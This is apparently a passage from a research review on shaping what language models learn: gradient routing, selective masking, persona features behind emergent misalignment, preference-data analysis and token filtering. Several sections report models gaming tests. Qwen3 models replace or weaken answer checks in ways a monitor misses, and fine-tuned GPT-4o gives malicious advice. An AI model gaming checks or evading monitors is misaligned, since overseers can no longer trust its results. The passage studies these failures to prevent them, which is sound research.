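In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied the gradient from each example by a mask that depends on the example's label. In its simplest form, for the weights w_b of block b and an example i with label c:

new w_b = old w_b − η × m_b(c) × ∂L_i/∂w_b

A mask of 1 gives the ordinary update, and a mask of 0 leaves the block unchanged. The mask affects only the update, so blocks with either mask value still contribute to the model's prediction.

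Suppose a network has a general block A and a removable block B, and their outputs add up. Let a and b be the amounts that each contributes to the right prediction on virology text, and let the loss be ½(1 − a − b)², which is zero when the contributions sum to 1. Both start at 0, so the gradient is −1 for each. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| | Ordinary training | Mask of 0 for A and 1 for B |
|---|---|---|
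| After one step | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | a = 0, b = 0.1 |
| After many steps | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Contribution left with B off | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary training spreads the knowledge over both blocks, so switching off block B removes only half of it, whereas training with the mask puts all of it in B.

The developer switches off B by setting its weights to zero or deleting its neurons. The rest of the network still runs, but later layers were trained with B's output present and may depend on it. The developer can address this by briefly fine-tuning the network afterwards, or by keeping B off for some of the ordinary text during training.

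### Removing forests and viruses

Cloud and colleagues first tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of forests. They counted any story containing words such as "tree" or "woodland" as a forest story, and these made up 20% of the training data. The researchers added new neurons to some layers and reduced the learning rate of the original neurons on selected tokens in the forest stories, sometimes to below zero. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on non-forest stories.

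When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones and training from scratch. The advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. When every forest story was labelled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to relearn. After a correction for routing's general damage, it did only about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted topic.

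A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They switched those neurons off, repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary web text, and then retrained it on two documents about hazardous biology. The table gives the loss at each stage.

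| Text | Before removal | Neurons off | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Same, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Switching off the neurons worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on biology, so the removal became selective only after the repair. By the end, perplexity was about 20% higher than at the start on hazardous biology and 3% higher on web text. The second row shows that the model lost more than the ability to predict the 20 tokens. But the loss of knowledge was modest, and two documents are a weak test of relearning.

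### Selective gradient masking

Part of the damage came from where Cloud and colleagues placed the mask. They blocked gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. It let some weights outside the chosen block learn from the unwanted text as well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead computed all the gradients normally and then set those for the general weights to zero. They called this selective gradient masking, and divided the training text into three groups:

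| Text | Making the prediction | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Removable block only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Removable block off | General weights only |

The last group teaches the model to work without the block, so it needs no repair after removal.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The removable block contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers compared masking against two data filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

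They expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 1% of the computing power. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Subject | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

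The filters improved general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training the same, so more of it went to other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter but left the model with less general knowledge. However, it kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. Runs that targeted military history and warfare instead of biology showed similar trade-offs.

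To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either masking or the strict filter. A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so they repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model was about as resistant to relearning as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easy to recover.

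### Why unlabelled text can update the right block

If a developer has labels for all the unwanted text, it is simpler to leave that text out of the training data. Gradient routing is most useful when some labels are missing, and it then depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates useful features in the removable block. Those features also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error to correct and gives the rest of the network a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

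Suppose that labelled and unlabelled virology texts alternate in the two-block example. Block B learns from every text and A from every second one, so a ends at about ⅓ and b at about ⅔. Switching off B now removes two-thirds of the knowledge. A filter would drop the labelled half, but the unlabelled half would still train the whole network, whose contribution would eventually reach 1.

In a real network, more of the learning may happen in B. The gradient for a weight that leaves a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. If B already has neurons that are active on virology text, their outgoing weights therefore receive a strong update, while those of inactive neurons in A receive none.

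Absorption can spread to related tokens. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed gradients for the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", were also closely aligned with that entry. Absorption did not occur in DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own block and uses only one block at a time. This fits the explanation, because a block that takes no part in a prediction cannot reduce that prediction's error.

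*Beyond Data Filtering* measured how much knowledge escapes the block. Its researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They defined leakage as:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

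With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

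Low leakage can still let through a fair amount of knowledge. Forty per cent of the Spanish text is about 287 million tokens, and 2% of that is nearly 6 million tokens. Spanish is also an easy case because many of its tokens never occur in English.

The evidence for how absorption works is mixed. Shilov and colleagues compared gradient sizes, relative to the weights, on text without masking. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the removable block than English text did, but both languages produced updates of similar size to the general weights, which seems at odds with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

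### When labels are wrong

In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied how often the classifier missed Spanish text and how often it flagged harmless text. Masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and the advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. The model's English was usually somewhat worse after masking than after filtering, though the difference shrank as the classifier became less accurate.

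This matters because accurate labels are scarce. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier for hazardous biology in the Deep Ignorance project caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, so the filter discarded over 8% of the training data. With gradient routing, a developer could set a stricter threshold for flagging text, which would flag less text by mistake, and rely on absorption for the hazardous text the classifier misses.

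However, the Spanish experiment left out labels at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual or disguised examples. If the missed text has little in common with the labelled text, the block may have no features that help predict it. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect, because articles on other subjects can contain biology that article-level labels miss.

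Some versions also need consistent labels. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) isolates passages that a model memorises word for word by giving each passage its own set of removable neurons. Each repetition of a passage must use the same set. When half of the labels were inconsistent, the method isolated memorised text less well.

### One model with several removable modules

A single removable block gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the capability and one without. A company could offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. But the model with the block must be good at virology, and strict masking makes this difficult. Before removal, the masked Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because so few weights could learn from the labelled text. With a larger block and looser masks, the penalty was 30% before removal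 and 88% after.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP block. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the general weights only some of the time. Ordinary text updates the general weights, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the model works well whether a module is on or off.

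They first trained a 26-million-parameter model on stories with 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. In one test prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. The model continued the story with Samuel finding a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The table gives compute ratios. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything did 77% of the way through its training. LoRA, the alternative method here, trains a small add-on for each topic after general training has finished. MaxEnt is an unlearning method.

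| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, which needed five training runs to produce the five versions. The ratios for removed topics look high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary language.

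Letting a topic's text update the general weights more often improves each capability but also makes it harder to remove. When the text never updated those weights, the ratio was 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and retraining brought the removed topics back to 0.97.

A second experiment used 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering, and both resisted retraining on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. A developer with complete labels could therefore get much the same result without gradient routing. With all four modules on, however, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, while combining LoRA add-ons worsened performance on every subject. In 400-million-parameter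 models with half of the labels missing, the removed subjects had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between kept and removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models grew. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to production models. They did not test whether later instruction training or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. They also measured only loss, so it is unclear how much practical help the models could still give with a dangerous task.

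*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a concurrent method that also puts knowledge into removable neurons, but targets many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

### Confining reward hacking to a removable part

Researchers have also used gradient routing on behaviour. If a developer uses a monitor to penalise cheating in reinforcement learning, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which weights to update. They added two small sets of neurons to a trained model, one of them removable. Flagged answers updated only the removable set, and other answers updated both.

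In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved number puzzles and also returned the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, which the monitor always detected, or by deleting the rule that each number could be used only once, which the monitor never detected. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, it replaced the check in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers switched off the removable neurons, it almost never cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

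A control experiment shows that routing mattered. Ward and colleagues added the same neurons but let every answer update both sets. When they then switched one set off, the model solved as many puzzles but cheated about 22% of the time.

Absorption may not explain this result. The model already earned full reward by replacing the check, so it had little to gain from other ways of cheating, which never developed. That explanation cannot apply to a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of programming transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time, while the model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time.

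These figures come from one training run per method. Even with no cheating in 99 tasks, the true rate could still be about 3%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had rates below about 5%, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary use. In exploratory experiments with small models, Ward and colleagues did not find as strong a separation of gradients as Shilov and colleagues had reported.

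Routing can also fail if the model starts to cheat in every answer, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. Skills needed for the real task can form in the removable neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. In several of the smaller experiments, a simple penalty gave better performance on the intended task than routing did.

### How much the method owes to interpretability

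Developers can use gradient routing without knowing how a model carries out a task. They need labels for some of the data and a block of weights, and they can choose the block almost arbitrarily. To test unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues used gradient masks to plant personal details in weights they had picked at random. Roland and colleagues found that it made little difference whether their modules were extra neurons or LoRA add-ons.

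Interpretability mainly helped by showing why a method like gradient routing might be necessary. Cloud and colleagues point to the difficulty of finding the right part of a finished model, and they cite evidence that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons associated with it. These limits of interpretability findings prompted the change of method, but no particular finding guided its design.

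The resulting model is somewhat easier to understand because a developer knows what a block is for, but not how it works or whether the same knowledge exists elsewhere in the model. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could treat strong activity in a block as a warning that the model is using a restricted capability. This method would miss any use of knowledge that had leaked into the general weights.

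### Capabilities that overlap

Removing a capability is harder when the model needs the same knowledge for legitimate tasks. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a filter that removed all of it would make the model useless to biologists. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower part of this knowledge, but they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. The 38% penalty on related sciences in the Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of the size of this harm.

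Most tests so far have used subjects with fairly clear boundaries, such as Spanish or Lisp. A capacity for deception, which Cloud and colleagues mention as a possible target, would be much harder to label and might share most of its mechanisms with ordinary skills, such as predicting what other people believe. Even if a capability were removed completely, a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

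## Internal features used to choose and correct training data

Gradient routing leaves unwanted examples in the training data and controls which weights learn from them. Developers can instead remove or change the examples, but they first need to know what a model would learn from each one. Reading the examples may not be enough, because a model can learn something much broader than they appear to contain. Researchers have used internal features to look for this broader learning, sometimes before training starts.

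### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in other contexts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 requests in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They tested each copy on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

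Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the more damaging data was also harder to spot by reading. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

### Comparing features before and after training

To find out what had changed inside the models, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer:

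1. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much they had increased.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten features to see whether their behaviour improved.
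4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly to work out what it represented.

The most influential feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is stronger evidence, because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment in the original model.

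Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss on fine-tuning examples that contain such advice. But the same character also recommends crime, so the change affects the model's answers on many subjects besides cars.

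Two later studies support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and used matched random directions as controls, which makes it less likely that the persona is only an after-the-fact description of the damage. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

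### A warning sign and a simple repair

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples, each totaling 6,000. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the examples were bad. Misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts only when the share of bad examples was larger. A 25% share was enough for health advice, and a 75% share was enough for code.

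The signal was early in that it appeared at a lower share of bad data. The experiment compared separate finished models, so it does not show that a developer would get a warning partway through a training run that later goes wrong. The signal might also have been a false positive in models that were still safe. One other case suggests that the feature can detect problems the prompts miss. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% for misalignment on the prompts, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found that the model had become more deceptive.

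Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could read descriptions of 100 features, but would have to work out which mattered. The researchers also note that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the persona features were probably among those that changed most. They might be harder to find after a longer and more varied training run.

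Repairing the model was easier. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, and on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

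This repair did not need the interpretability finding, because it used ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples chosen without using any feature. The finding may explain why so few examples were enough, since weakening one character could be quicker than correcting many separate behaviours. Only steering and the warning signal required the finding, and a developer might be able to replace the warning signal by having another language model check the training examples for errors.

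### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire cites emergent misalignment as evidence that developers struggle to anticipate unintended signals in their data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) tested the company's approach on a more ordinary kind of training, using Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

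Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model to favour the chosen responses. If P is the probability the model gives a response and P₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, then:

Δ = log(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Here β is a fixed number, and σ converts its input to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. But the loss doesn't include why a response was chosen, so if chosen responses happen to contain more bold text or flattery, the model can learn to produce those too.

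To predict such lessons, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. They then analysed the pairs in three steps:

1. They grouped features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 groups.
2. They sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to which features were active in either response. The sorting ignored which response was chosen, because otherwise it would have built in the preferences they wanted to measure.
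3. For each topic and feature group, they measured whether the features appeared more in chosen or rejected responses, compared with the rest of the dataset.

For one pair and one feature group, the score is

u = (features active only in the chosen response − features active only in the rejected response) / features in the group

Suppose a group has ten features related to refusal. If one is active only in the chosen response and six only in the rejected response, u is −0.5. If u averages −0.3 on dangerous requests and 0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, and the researchers would predict that DPO will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. They kept only the differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

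They then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes in feature groups accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second method, which started from groups of similar prompts, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects on the model were harder to detect.

Bhalla and colleagues measured both the prediction and the result behind the higher figure with sparse autoencoder features, using prompts from Dolci itself. The figure therefore shows that the features track what DPO changes on familiar prompts, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in general. Separate safety tests confirmed one important prediction from the analysis, which had found pairs in which the chosen response complied with a dangerous request. After DPO, the rate of harmful answers rose from 15.7%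 to 21.7%.

The prompt-based method also found that Dolci rewarded some strange behaviours: giving flattering answers to speculative physics questions, writing fan fiction with questionable content, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. Dolci also rewarded adding links to answers on sensitive topics, and the model almost always invented these links.

### Four ways to correct the lesson

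*Anatomy of Post-Training* treats several existing methods as ways to "explain away" an unwanted concept, so that the model has less reason to learn it:

- Filtering removes pairs, or individual tokens, that teach the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. The model can attribute the behaviour to the instruction, which the developer later removes.
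- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, like the preventative steering in earlier work on persona vectors.
- Reward shaping changes how much the model learns from each pair, based on how strongly the two responses express the concept.

The researchers first tried the corrections on traits they had planted. They altered about 5% of the training data to make models cheerful, overconfident or prone to using the word "goblin". That word appeared in half of one model's responses to a set of test tasks. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which do not depend on a few words.

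For the safety problem, they scored each response along the model's refusal direction, using the model as it was before DPO, and added the difference to the loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

The scores stay fixed throughout training, unlike the rewards a probe can give to a model's new answers. Suppose λ is −2. At the start of training, Δ is 0 and every pair would normally produce an update of relative strength 0.5. If the rejected response refuses and the chosen one complies, the score difference is −1 and the strength falls to about 0.12. If the chosen response refuses and the difference is 1, the strength rises to about 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that discourage refusal and more from pairs that encourage it.

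The table gives the share of harmful answers, then the share of harmless requests the model answered. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7%, 88.8% | 21.7%, 98.8% | 5.9%, 82.0% | 15.6%, 96.0% | 4.0%, 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0%, 89.6% | 13.2%, 98.0% | 9.4%, 91.6% | 5.8%, 93.2% | 1.4%, 80.4% |
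| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0%, 90.0% | 14.3%, 100.0% | 11.6%, 99.6% | 5.1%, 97.6% | 3.4%, 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4%, 88.4% | 19.7%, 97.6% | 17.9%, 98.4% | 5.0%, 94.0% | 0.3%, 85.6% |

The Tulu 3 70B experiments used a different preference dataset, so they show that the corrections can work elsewhere but do not test the predictions about Dolci. With reward shaping, accuracy on general tasks stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO.

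Bhalla and colleagues consider reward shaping the most consistent method. All four models gave the fewest harmful answers when trained with it, but three of them also answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. Filtering is a better choice for a developer who wants to keep most of DPO's gains in helpfulness. These results come from the best settings the researchers tried, so they may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

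Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safety, and the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering worked poorly when they applied it to the chosen responses, possibly because the model learned to counteract it. Applying it to the rejected responses lowered Tulu 3 70B's rate of harmful answers to 8.8%.

### How much the features added

The safety corrections used a refusal direction, which is simpler to find than sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder was mainly useful for showing that the dataset discouraged refusal. Safety tests might also have revealed this, but only after DPO training. Searching the rejected responses for standard refusal phrases would be another useful comparison, because it might find many of the same pairs.

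The researchers compared tools for reducing one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Filters and rewards based on simple probes often reduced all the habits together, because the probes detected a general "style" instead of the chosen habit. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the chosen habit less. One feature may cover bold text in only some contexts, so a filter that uses it would miss the rest.

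For two of the stranger lessons in Dolci, the researchers also tried plain text searches. Lower numbers in the table are better. The fan-fiction and physics scores rate how strongly the answers showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | DPO | Best correction using internals | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | – |
| Fan-fiction content | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
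| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 399 | 354 |
| Praise in physics answers | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | – |

Text searches did better in both comparisons, though only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing pairs whose chosen response contained a web address reduced invented links the most. This filter removed 3.75% of the dataset, yet the model still produced almost ten times as many invented links as before DPO. Features had helped to discover these behaviours but were little help in preventing them.

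### Filtering individual tokens

Developers can also filter the much larger set of text that a model learns from before fine-tuning. Filters usually keep or discard whole documents, but an article about farming can contain a single sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep related knowledge, such as biology.

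The researchers obtained their labels from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature, and another selected about 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average activation on it. A token next to a medical one also counted if any medical feature was active on it, and the researchers repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

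Running Gemma and the autoencoder over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used them to label a sample and trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to label the rest. They then tried two kinds of filtering. Masking left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

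The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These are compute penalties of about 99.99% and 97% in the terms used for gradient routing. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to random guessing.

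The advantage of token filtering grew with model size, but it depended on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by flagging more text, but the model then also loses more of its useful knowledge.

Interpretability contributed less than the headline result might suggest. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its surrounding text. Classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than those trained on labels from a sparse autoencoder. The resulting filters were only marginally less effective, though the gap widened as models grew. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing tokens instead of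 documents, and removing tokens does not require a sparse autoencoder.

### Filtering whole documents in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler filter on larger models and a more dangerous subject. A language model extracted key terms from papers related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents used in the main training phase. A weaker version used a trained classifier to keep some harmless documents in the final training phase that the term filter would have removed. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

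| | Deep Ignorance | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Knowledge removed | Biological threats | Medicine |
| Source of labels | Key terms, sometimes with a classifier | Sparse autoencoder, then a classifier |
| Test of relearning | Up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | Tokens needed to match an unfiltered model |

The filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods applied after training. Document filtering looked much weaker in the experiments on medicine. Relearning medicine took only about 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations. Relative to RMU, it took 3 times as many tokens after token masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

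These results do not necessarily conflict. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, compared their filter with different methods, and measured relearning with exam questions instead of loss. No one has tested token filtering on biological threats in a model of the same size, so it is unclear whether the method would improve on Deep Ignorance by a similar margin.

The project also found that filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful activations, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

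### How removing data changes what the rest teaches

Removing examples of a behaviour does not always stop a model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues removed the group of fan-fiction prompts, 0.3% of the preference data, but DPO still increased the unwanted content. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. They think the model already had the tendency, and that other preference pairs strengthened it by rewarding related kinds of writing. If so, a developer who searches only the current dataset may miss the source of the problem.

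O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing removed text with false information about biological threats, which they expected to make the real information harder to learn. They mixed rewritten scientific papers into the last phase of training, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

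Earlier studies suggested another risk, that filtering toxic text out of training data can make models worse at recognising it and therefore harder to train to respond well to it. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same was true of medical knowledge by training their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

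The researchers suggest that token removal makes this task easy because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text, by contrast, often uses ordinary words in a harmful way. Their explanation also implies that filtered models should struggle to tell one removed subject from another, and probes confirmed this for neurology and infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to train it to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering those about neurology.

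## Internal signals used as rewards to reduce hallucination

When Goodfire used a refusal direction to correct preference data, it scored every response before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and each one needs a score. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code. Hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, are harder to score because someone has to look up each claim. In February 2026, Goodfire published a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which takes the score from the model's own activations.

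RLFR is the first demonstration of what Goodfire calls intentional design, which means using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. In its essay on the idea, Goodfire compares this to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Goodfire also imagines a language model that follows a written constitution, observes what each example would teach, and decides which lessons to keep. RLFR is much less ambitious, since it changes only the source of the reward and keeps the training algorithm the same.

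### From a doubtful claim to a reward

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes experiments on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers gave it about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly 5 million claims in the answers and checked them using web search. It found support for 65% of the claims, judged 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.

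The researchers used these labels, and similar grades for attempted corrections, to train four probes on Gemma's activations. The probes are larger than the simple linear classifiers in most of the earlier experiments, and one is a small four-layer transformer. They work in sequence:

1. The localisation probe marks the words that make up a factual claim, such as a name or a date.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. In the final tests, a probability above 0.7 triggered the next step.
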